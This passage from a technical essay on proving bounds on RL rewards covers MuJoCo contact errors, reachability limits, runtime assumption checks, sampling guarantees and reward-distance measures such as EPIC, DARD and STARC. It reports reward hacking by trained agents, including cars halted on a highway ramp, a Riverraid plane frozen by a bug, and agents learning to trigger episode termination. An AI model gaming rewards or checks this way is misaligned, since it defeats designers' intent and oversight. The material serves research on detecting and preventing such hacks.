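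The uncertain moment of impact makes this worse, because the set of possible states may overlap the floor during many consecutive steps. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) calls handling such crossings efficiently one of the main challenges in the field, and says that existing methods enclose the crossings from different times in a single simple shape. In *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025) also write that existing ways of storing sets either become inaccurate or "suffer exponential blow-up after discrete jumps." They propose a shape that stores the sets for several cases together without merging them.

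### Small differences that grow

Suppose a puck glides without friction between two round posts a meter apart and bounces off each without losing speed. The radii of the puck and a post add up to 5 centimeters. In one run the puck hits the first post exactly head-on, and in another it hits 0.1 millimeters off-center.

The off-center puck leaves at an angle of 0.004 radians, so it is about 4 millimeters off-center when it reaches the other post. The bounce there turns it much further, and it returns to the first post about 17 centimeters off-center and misses. Each bounce has multiplied the difference by roughly 40.

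A better analyzer can reduce the wrapping effect described in the previous section, but it can't reduce this growth, because the puck can take either path. If the starting position is uncertain by 0.1 millimeters, any sound analysis has to include both the case where the puck hits the post and the case where it misses. According to MuJoCo's documentation, even the smallest numerical difference between two states becomes significant over time, especially with contact, and this is true of any rigid-body simulator and of the real world.

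Simultaneous impacts cause another kind of sensitivity, since the outcome can depend on which one the model handles first. The research poster *Contact aware Control of Dynamic Manipulation* presents a model that allows the impacts to happen in any order. This avoids guessing the order but produces a larger set of possible outcomes.

The growth in positions may not matter much for a reward bound that covers every policy. An agent that controls the puck could probably steer it anywhere on the table, so the true reachable set is large anyway. The growth is more harmful when a bound depends on a quantity that should stay small, such as how far a finger sinks into a ball.

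### A solver that stops early

The minimization in MuJoCo has one exact solution, but the solver only approximates it. The solver starts from a guess and improves it until the remaining error is small or it reaches an iteration limit. According to MuJoCo's documentation, it usually stops before it has fully converged.

One common method for computing contact forces, projected Gauss-Seidel, adjusts one force at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose two contacts on the same object should each carry 10 newtons, and a force at either contact has 90% as much effect on the other contact as on its own. If the solver starts from zero, its first pass gives 19 and 1.9 newtons. After ten passes the forces are about 11.4 and 8.8 newtons, and if the solver stops there, the simulator uses those forces to move the object.

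This example is harder than typical robot models, for which the MuJoCo developers found that ten passes were enough. They have since replaced this method with a faster default. MuJoCo also starts from the previous step's forces when that gives a better first guess, so an exact analysis has to treat those forces as part of the state.

An analyst could use the exact solution plus a margin for the solver's remaining error instead of tracking each iteration. MuJoCo's documentation gives a formula that bounds the gap between an unfinished solution's objective value and the minimum. But the analyst must add the margin at every simulation step, and later contacts can magnify it.

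In simulators with hard contact, the solver can also determine values that the physics does not. Beker and colleagues give the example of a box resting on its four corners, where the laws of motion fix the total force but not how the corners share it. If the box weighs 40 newtons, each corner could carry 10, or two opposite corners could carry 20 each and the others nothing. The simulator's result can depend on the solver's first guess and the order in which it processes the contacts. If the reward code subtracts the largest contact force, the penalty is 10 in one case and 20 in the other, although the box sits still in both.

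### An undecidable problem in three dimensions

A system that combines continuous motion with sudden switches is called a *hybrid system*. For some very simple hybrid systems, no algorithm can always decide which states are reachable.

Suppose we divide space into finitely many flat-sided regions and give each a fixed velocity. A point moves in a straight line through each region and changes direction at the borders. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proved that reachability is undecidable for such systems with three or more variables. That is, no algorithm can take any such system, a starting point and a target and always determine correctly whether the point reaches the target. They found an algorithm that can do this for systems with two variables. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) states both results, and *Deciding Reachability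 for 3-Dimensional Multi-Linear Systems* (2011) gives the same boundary between two and three dimensions.

Proofs of this kind build a hybrid system that imitates a computer program. For instance, the digits of a coordinate can store the program's memory, and the regions can carry out its instructions. The point reaches the target exactly when the program finishes, so a method that could always predict whether the point reaches the target would also solve Turing's halting problem.

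One objection is that such a system needs perfect accuracy, because its memory may take up any number of digits. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) discusses this objection and cites an undecidability result for hybrid systems that tolerate small disturbances.

Like Rice's theorem, these results don't strictly apply to a simulator on a real computer, because its memory is finite. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) treats a related problem, with limits on both time and precision, as a search for a path in a graph. For a simulated robot hand, that graph would be far too large to search.

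### Ideal physics and simulator code

A proof about ideal physics can miss hacks that exist only in the simulator's code, as with the ideal spring in the previous section. For example, a proof that solid walls stop every ramp would miss the hiders' trick of pushing a ramp through a wall.

Beker and colleagues describe two errors that come from the simplified formulas, not from rounding. A common simplification makes sliding bodies rise slightly. In its simplest version, with 4-millisecond time steps and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a box sliding at 1 meter per second would float 2 millimeters above the table. Soft contact also weakens static friction, so a pen held between two fingers slowly slips down no matter how hard the fingers press.

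According to MuJoCo's documentation, the rise is numerically small and can even be realistic for soft surfaces. MuJoCo offers an optional correction for the slipping, but the correction can occasionally make complex contacts unstable.

Some differences come from design choices that save computing time or prevent crashes. When MuJoCo checks for collisions, by default it replaces an irregular shape with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that contains it. It normally ignores collisions between two moving parts that are directly joined. If it detects invalid or extremely large numbers, it resets the state.

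| Situation | Ideal rigid bodies | Simulator code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A box slides across a table | It stays on the table | It can rise slightly |
| Two fingers hold a pen firmly | The pen stays in place | The pen can slip slowly |
| A ball falls into a cup | It lands inside | It can land on an invisible lid |
| An arm bends at the elbow | Its two parts can't overlap | They can overlap |
| A speed becomes extremely large | The motion continues | The state can reset |

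MuJoCo draws the cup's original shape, so a designer who watches a video may not realize that the opening is solid. The reset is another sudden jump that an analysis has to include, like the respawns discussed earlier.

Analyzing the exact program also has a drawback, because MuJoCo guarantees identical results only within one version and on the same type of processor, so an update could invalidate a proof that depends on every digit. It is more practical to analyze the simulator's own formulas, including soft contacts and convex hulls, with a margin for rounding and for the solver stopping before it converges. Such a proof would cover all the errors in the table if it also included the resets.

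Collision detection results need the same care. Beker and colleagues report a comparison of eight methods for computing contact points, none of which was correct in every test. An analysis that assumes perfect contact points will miss errors like the false contacts that threw cans out of baskets.

### What researchers have proved about contact

*Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple two-dimensional walking robot with four state variables: the length and angle of the standing leg, and how fast each changes. Each step has one impact, when the other foot lands. The method starts with an ellipsoid of states around the normal gait, follows it through one step and the impact, and checks that the result fits inside the original. If it does, the robot stays near its gait for any number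 of steps.

The calculation took about 20 seconds. Earlier methods needed 17.7 minutes and about 36 hours for a similar walker, although Madabushi and colleagues caution that the times are not directly comparable. The slowest, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Borquez, Peng and colleagues extend it to a wider range of switching systems in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*.

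*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) studies real robot arms that hit a board. Its model has five state variables, one possible contact and two-second movements. The equations are linear, with enough added uncertainty to cover every recorded measurement. Fitting that uncertainty to ten recordings took 229 or 806 seconds, depending on the method.

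The model's reachable sets also contained the measurements at three impact speeds that Tang and Althoff had not used for fitting. The sets didn't fully contain the measurements from a faster impact, which tilted the robot's mounting. Adding one recording at that speed fixed this. A learning agent may seek out the unusual states that no recording covers, so relying on this approach to find reward hacks would be risky.

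*Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, uses such methods to verify that collisions between a robot and a person are safe. According to the paper, existing methods could not do this.

The proofs for the walker and the robot arm both leave out friction. The walker's standing foot can't slip because the model pins it to the ground, and the arm's model ignores sideways contact forces. Both proofs also assume a given controller or series of commands. A proof that covers every policy for a hand with ten sliding contacts would be a much larger task, and nobody seems to have published one.

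It is unclear whether anyone has formally verified even part of a widely used physics engine. MuJoCo has an optional check that works backward from the computed motion to the forces and reports any mismatch, but it tests only the individual steps it is run on.

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, could help with smaller parts of an engine. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) explains that such proofs can cover algorithms as well as physical models, and that a person or an AI system can search for the proof while a separate small program checks it. For reward bounds, a useful first theorem might limit how much speed the contact solver can add in one step. The theorem would hold only under its assumptions, so someone would still have to confirm that they match the code.

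### Environments small enough to list

In a grid world, the simulator itself can produce the exact reachable set:

```python
reached = {start}
to_check = [start]
while to_check:
    state = to_check.pop()
    for action in actions:
        new = step(state, action)
        if new not in reached:
            reached.add(new)
            to_check.append(new)
```

The program tries every action in every state it finds and stops when nothing new appears. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with five cells. It picks up a key when it enters the second cell. The fourth cell has a locked door, which opens permanently when the agent enters with the key. The goal is in the fifth cell. Five positions, with or without the key and with the door open or closed, make 20 combinations, but the program reaches only 9 of them.

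If the reward code gives a reward of 10 for standing at the goal while the door is closed, an analysis of the code alone will warn about it. The list of reachable states shows that this is a false alarm, because it contains no such state. Because the program calls the environment's own `step` function, it also finds states that are reachable only because of a bug. For this to work, `state` must contain everything that affects the future, including hidden counters. If the environment is random, the program must try every possible outcome of each step.

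The same list gives the highest possible return. Let V₀(s) = 0 for every state s. With k steps left, the best return is

Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of [reward + γVₖ₋₁(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. A grid with 64 cells, four directions for the agent to face, one key and one door has at most 1,024 states. With three actions, finding the best return over 100 steps means computing the sum in brackets about 300,000 times, which a computer can do in seconds. A designer could use this to discover before training that walking in circles pays.

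Checking every state quickly becomes impractical for contact simulators. If we allow only 100 values for each variable, four variables give 100 million states, which a computer can list. Twelve variables give 10²⁴ states, and checking a billion per second would take about 32 million years. Even then the result wouldn't be a proof, because two states that round to the same values can behave very differently after a contact.

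## What can be guaranteed when the environment is only partly known?

A designer who can't analyze the simulator can still check the environment assumptions at every training step, which ensures that no reward above a chosen bound reaches the agent. Running many episodes gives a weaker guarantee that covers only the policy that produced them. Methods that compare rewards over plausible transitions can often tell good rewards from bad ones but can miss the glitches that a hack would use.

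### Checking the assumptions during training

Software engineers often divide a proof between a program and its surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes the usual form, an *assume-guarantee contract*, which guarantees what the program will do if an assumption about its environment holds. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that proving the guarantee doesn't rule out errors at run time, because nobody can confirm the assumption until the environment is fixed. They prove the guarantee in advance and monitor the assumption while the program runs.

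For the fingertip reward, the assumption is d ≥ 0.05 and the guarantee is a reward of at most 1/0.06, or 16.7. The check takes two extra lines:

```python
def checked_reward(fingertip, ball_center):
    d = distance(fingertip, ball_center)
    if not d >= 0.05:
        raise AssumptionFailed(d)      # ends the episode
    return 1 / (d + 0.01)
```

This function never returns more than 16.7, however the simulator behaves, so the designer doesn't have to analyze the simulator. If the finger sinks 0.04 meters into the ball, the episode ends and the agent never receives the reward of 50. The condition is written as `not d >= 0.05` rather than `d < 0.05` because a failed calculation can produce the special value "not a number", which only the first form catches.

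Replacing d with the larger of d and 0.05 would give the same bound, but it would hide the fault. With the check, the designer learns that the ball is soft. The designer can also detect an assumption that no state satisfies, because every episode stops at its first step.

A check like this covers only what has happened so far. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, notes that a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes. A million episodes without an alarm don't prove that the simulator keeps the ball solid.

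In a simulator with soft contacts, a finger resting on the ball always sinks in slightly, so the strict check would stop the episode whenever the robot performed its task. The designer could relax the assumption to d ≥ 0.049, which raises the bound to 16.9. An agent could then earn 1.7% more by pressing a millimeter into the ball, which is probably harmless. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) calls for assumptions whose failure usually means real danger, and it bounds the chance that a run stays safe even though its assumption has failed. It also splits complicated assumptions into parts that are easier to monitor. Monitoring should be easier in a simulator than on a real robot, since the check can read exact positions instead of estimating them from sensors.

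Ending the episode also changes the environment in a way that an agent can learn to exploit. In the ball task every reward is positive, so an agent has a reason to avoid triggering the check and losing future reward. Suppose instead that an agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches a goal 200 steps away. It could avoid nearly all of that loss by breaking an assumption now. The designer could prevent this by giving stopped episodes the lowest possible return or by leaving them out of training. Flagging the episodes and reading the flags a week later would not prevent it, because the agent would already have learned from them.

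The check also depends on the numbers it receives. Sokolsky and colleagues warn that an input library may change the format of the data before it reaches the program, so they also prove that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations. If a wrapper supplied positions in centimeters, a fingertip 1 centimeter from the ball's center would give d = 1 and pass the check.

Even a perfect check of the assumed range can't catch a hack that stays within it. A fingertip hovering a millimeter above the ball earns 16.4 per step, 98% of the reward for touching it. Similarly, a coding sandbox can confirm before grading that the test files are unchanged, but a wrong program can still pass if the tests are weak.

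Loops can also stay within the assumed range at every step. A designer who knows the maximum reward a legitimate run can earn could add a check that stops any run whose total exceeds it. For the robot that shuttles back and forth one meter from its goal, that maximum is 11, and the check would stop the robot during its sixth cycle.

### What many episodes can show

Episodes without an alarm support a statistical guarantee. Suppose a designer runs one fixed policy for N independent episodes and records the highest single-step reward in each. If M is the largest of these N numbers, the guarantee is about how likely a new episode is to contain a single-step reward above M.

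The designer first chooses a small probability ε, such as 0.001. Let q be the level that separates the top 0.1% of the policy's episodes from the rest. If M is at least q, a new episode exceeds M with probability at most ε. M is below q only if all N episodes stayed below q, and the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The claim therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ if

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

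For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 13,808.6, so the designer needs 13,809 episodes. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ for more confidence takes only about 50% more episodes, but lowering ε to 0.0001 while keeping δ at 10⁻⁶ takes about ten times as many, or 138,000. The simulator can be arbitrarily complicated, because the argument doesn't depend on how it works.

The guarantee doesn't limit how far a new episode can exceed M. If M is 10, about 1,000 of the next million episodes could exceed it, and some of those could earn 50. The guarantee also requires the episodes to be independent. If thousands of parallel simulators start from the same random seed, they may all produce the same episode.

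The main flaw is that the guarantee covers only the sampled policy, and training changes the policy. For example, the policy from the first section that keeps the fingertip 0.09 meters from the ball's center never earns more than 10. A sample of 13,809 episodes would confirm this, but another policy can earn 50 in the same simulator.

Even a tiny update can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose that in every state the new policy acts differently from the old one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one different action is up to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If no action differs, the episode unfolds as it would have under the old policy. The new policy therefore exceeds M with probability at most 0.1% + 9.5% = 9.6%. The old samples can't rule out a nearly hundredfold increase, though the true probability may not have risen at all.

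The designer could take a new sample after every update. For 1,000 updates, that means 13.8 million extra episodes, which may be feasible in a fast simulator. Each sample would still describe only the current policy, which the next update could change.

### Abrupt changes as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that behavior often changes abruptly as agents become more capable. A designer therefore may not be able to watch M rise and step in before anything goes badly wrong. They varied their agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Hacking appeared in five of their nine settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In four of those five, the true reward fell in a *phase transition*, an abrupt shift to a different kind of behavior.

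In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway could keep their speed. The flawed reward rose quickly at the model size where this behavior began, so the maximum reward measured on smaller models would probably have been too low for larger ones.

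A stopped car is an ordinary state, so no reasonable assumption about the environment would exclude it. The same study found a hack in the Atari game Riverraid that a check could have stopped. One reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and some agents exploited a simulator bug that held their plane at the start of a level while the game continued. Checking that the plane keeps moving would have revealed the exploit, if someone had thought to include that check.

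Pan and colleagues also tested whether software detectors could spot the problematic policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

The phase transitions appeared between separately trained models of different sizes, so they don't directly show that a single agent changes abruptly during training. The researchers had also chosen the flaws. Evidence from training runs suggests that an agent's behavior can shift, but it is less informative about how quickly. The hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing only after 380 million episodes, and in Deng and colleagues' 2026 experiments, hard-coded answers went from rare to dominant.

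Examining trained policies may also miss some ways of earning a high reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined 67 policies trained on simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts that earned a comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backward and the other by rocking in place.

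### Comparing two rewards without training

A designer sometimes has a trusted reward to compare with the new one. The trusted reward may be too slow to use in training, or may come from a small set of examples that people scored by hand. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes distance measures for this comparison and recommends them when true rewards are available. These measures compare the two rewards on a set of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

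The first of these measures was EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced. It begins by removing potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over a random action A and two random states S and S′, which EPIC draws independently of each other. If R consists only of the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages cancel it and the result is zero.

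EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 if the rewards agree apart from shaping and scale, and 1 if they are opposites.

A small distance comes with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for the new reward instead of the best policy for the trusted one, its loss, measured by the trusted reward, is at most

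16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the trusted reward. K depends on how well the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the two best policies make. If one of them is certain to make some transition at a given step, and that transition has a probability of one in a million in the coverage distribution, K is at least a million. With γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 1.6 billion times ‖R‖D, which is probably useless. If the coverage distribution leaves the transition out, there is no finite bound.

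Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. In their task, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two rewards learned from data.

| Reward | Distance from true reward, random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | True return after training |
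| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On transitions from random behavior or from an expert, Mirage looked better than either learned reward, but training on it gave by far the worst result. The mixture revealed the problem because in some of its episodes the agent got around the wall and then wandered off.

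Even if the sample includes a glitch, the distance may barely change. Suppose the fingertip reward has a standard deviation of 5 over the sample, and one transition in a million puts the finger deep inside the ball, where the code gives 50 instead of the intended 16.7. Ignoring the shaping step, the distance between the coded and intended rewards is about 0.003, although an agent that finds the glitch triples its reward.

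### Leaving out implausible transitions

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it asks for rewards on transitions that can't occur, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. Rewards learned from data have arbitrary values there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, which draws the next states from a model of the environment. Its adjusted reward is

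R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′.

One test used a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was about 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. DARD's result was right for that environment, since agents trained on the noisy reward did at least as well as those trained on the true one. In a robot-arm task, agents earned 82 with one learned reward and 33 with another. EPIC with random coverage rated the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better).

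This improvement depends on knowing which transitions are possible. For the bouncing balls, the researchers' model assumed that each ball keeps a constant velocity. Such a model would never predict a contact error throwing an object at 22 meters per second. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. DARD may then treat two rewards as equivalent even if they differ in every collision, unless the recorded data contains collisions.

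The running robot from an earlier section earns 400 when the game respawns it 20 meters away. EPIC would include jumps of that size, but DARD with a model of ordinary running would leave them out along with the noise, so a designer could miss this reward. Using the real simulator as the model, as the researchers did for the robot arm, helps only near the states in the data, because DARD looks just a step or two ahead. It would still miss a glitch that takes 50 unusual actions to reach.

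Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, address the related problem that most transitions are missing from real data. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages are meant to include rewards for all of them. In a simulation with eight states, EPIC's adjusted value for one transition should have been the same however the researchers shaped the reward. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

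Their method, SRRD, adds four averages, chosen so that shaping mostly cancels even when the data is incomplete. They prove that its worst-case error from leftover shaping is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the data contains nearly all the transitions that fit the environment's normal dynamics, an assumption that could hold even if a rare glitch is missing from the data.

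In one test, the researchers compared samples from two equivalent rewards on a 20 by 20 grid, using less than 10% of all transitions. SRRD came much closer than DARD to the correct distance of zero, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation. In a second test, they used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, across seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and more accurate than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II, for example, SRRD was 76.5% accurate, DARD 69.5% and EPIC 67.4%.

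These results are useful for sorting rewards, but the grid test only checks whether a method recognizes two rewards as equivalent. Unlike Mirage, it doesn't check whether the method notices a single dangerous difference. SRRD also can't distinguish an impossible transition from a possible one that nobody has sampled, since both are absent from the data.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give a stronger theoretical guarantee. They define a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss. They note that nobody has proved such bounds for DARD, and show that impossible transitions can still affect it. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

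In a continuous robot-arm task, their estimates were much rougher. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, came out about 0.9 apart, and two opposite rewards 1.7 apart. The theory also assumes that every state is reachable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues write that the analyst can simply remove any states that aren't. A short program can find the unreachable states in a small grid, but nobody knows which states are unreachable in a contact simulator.
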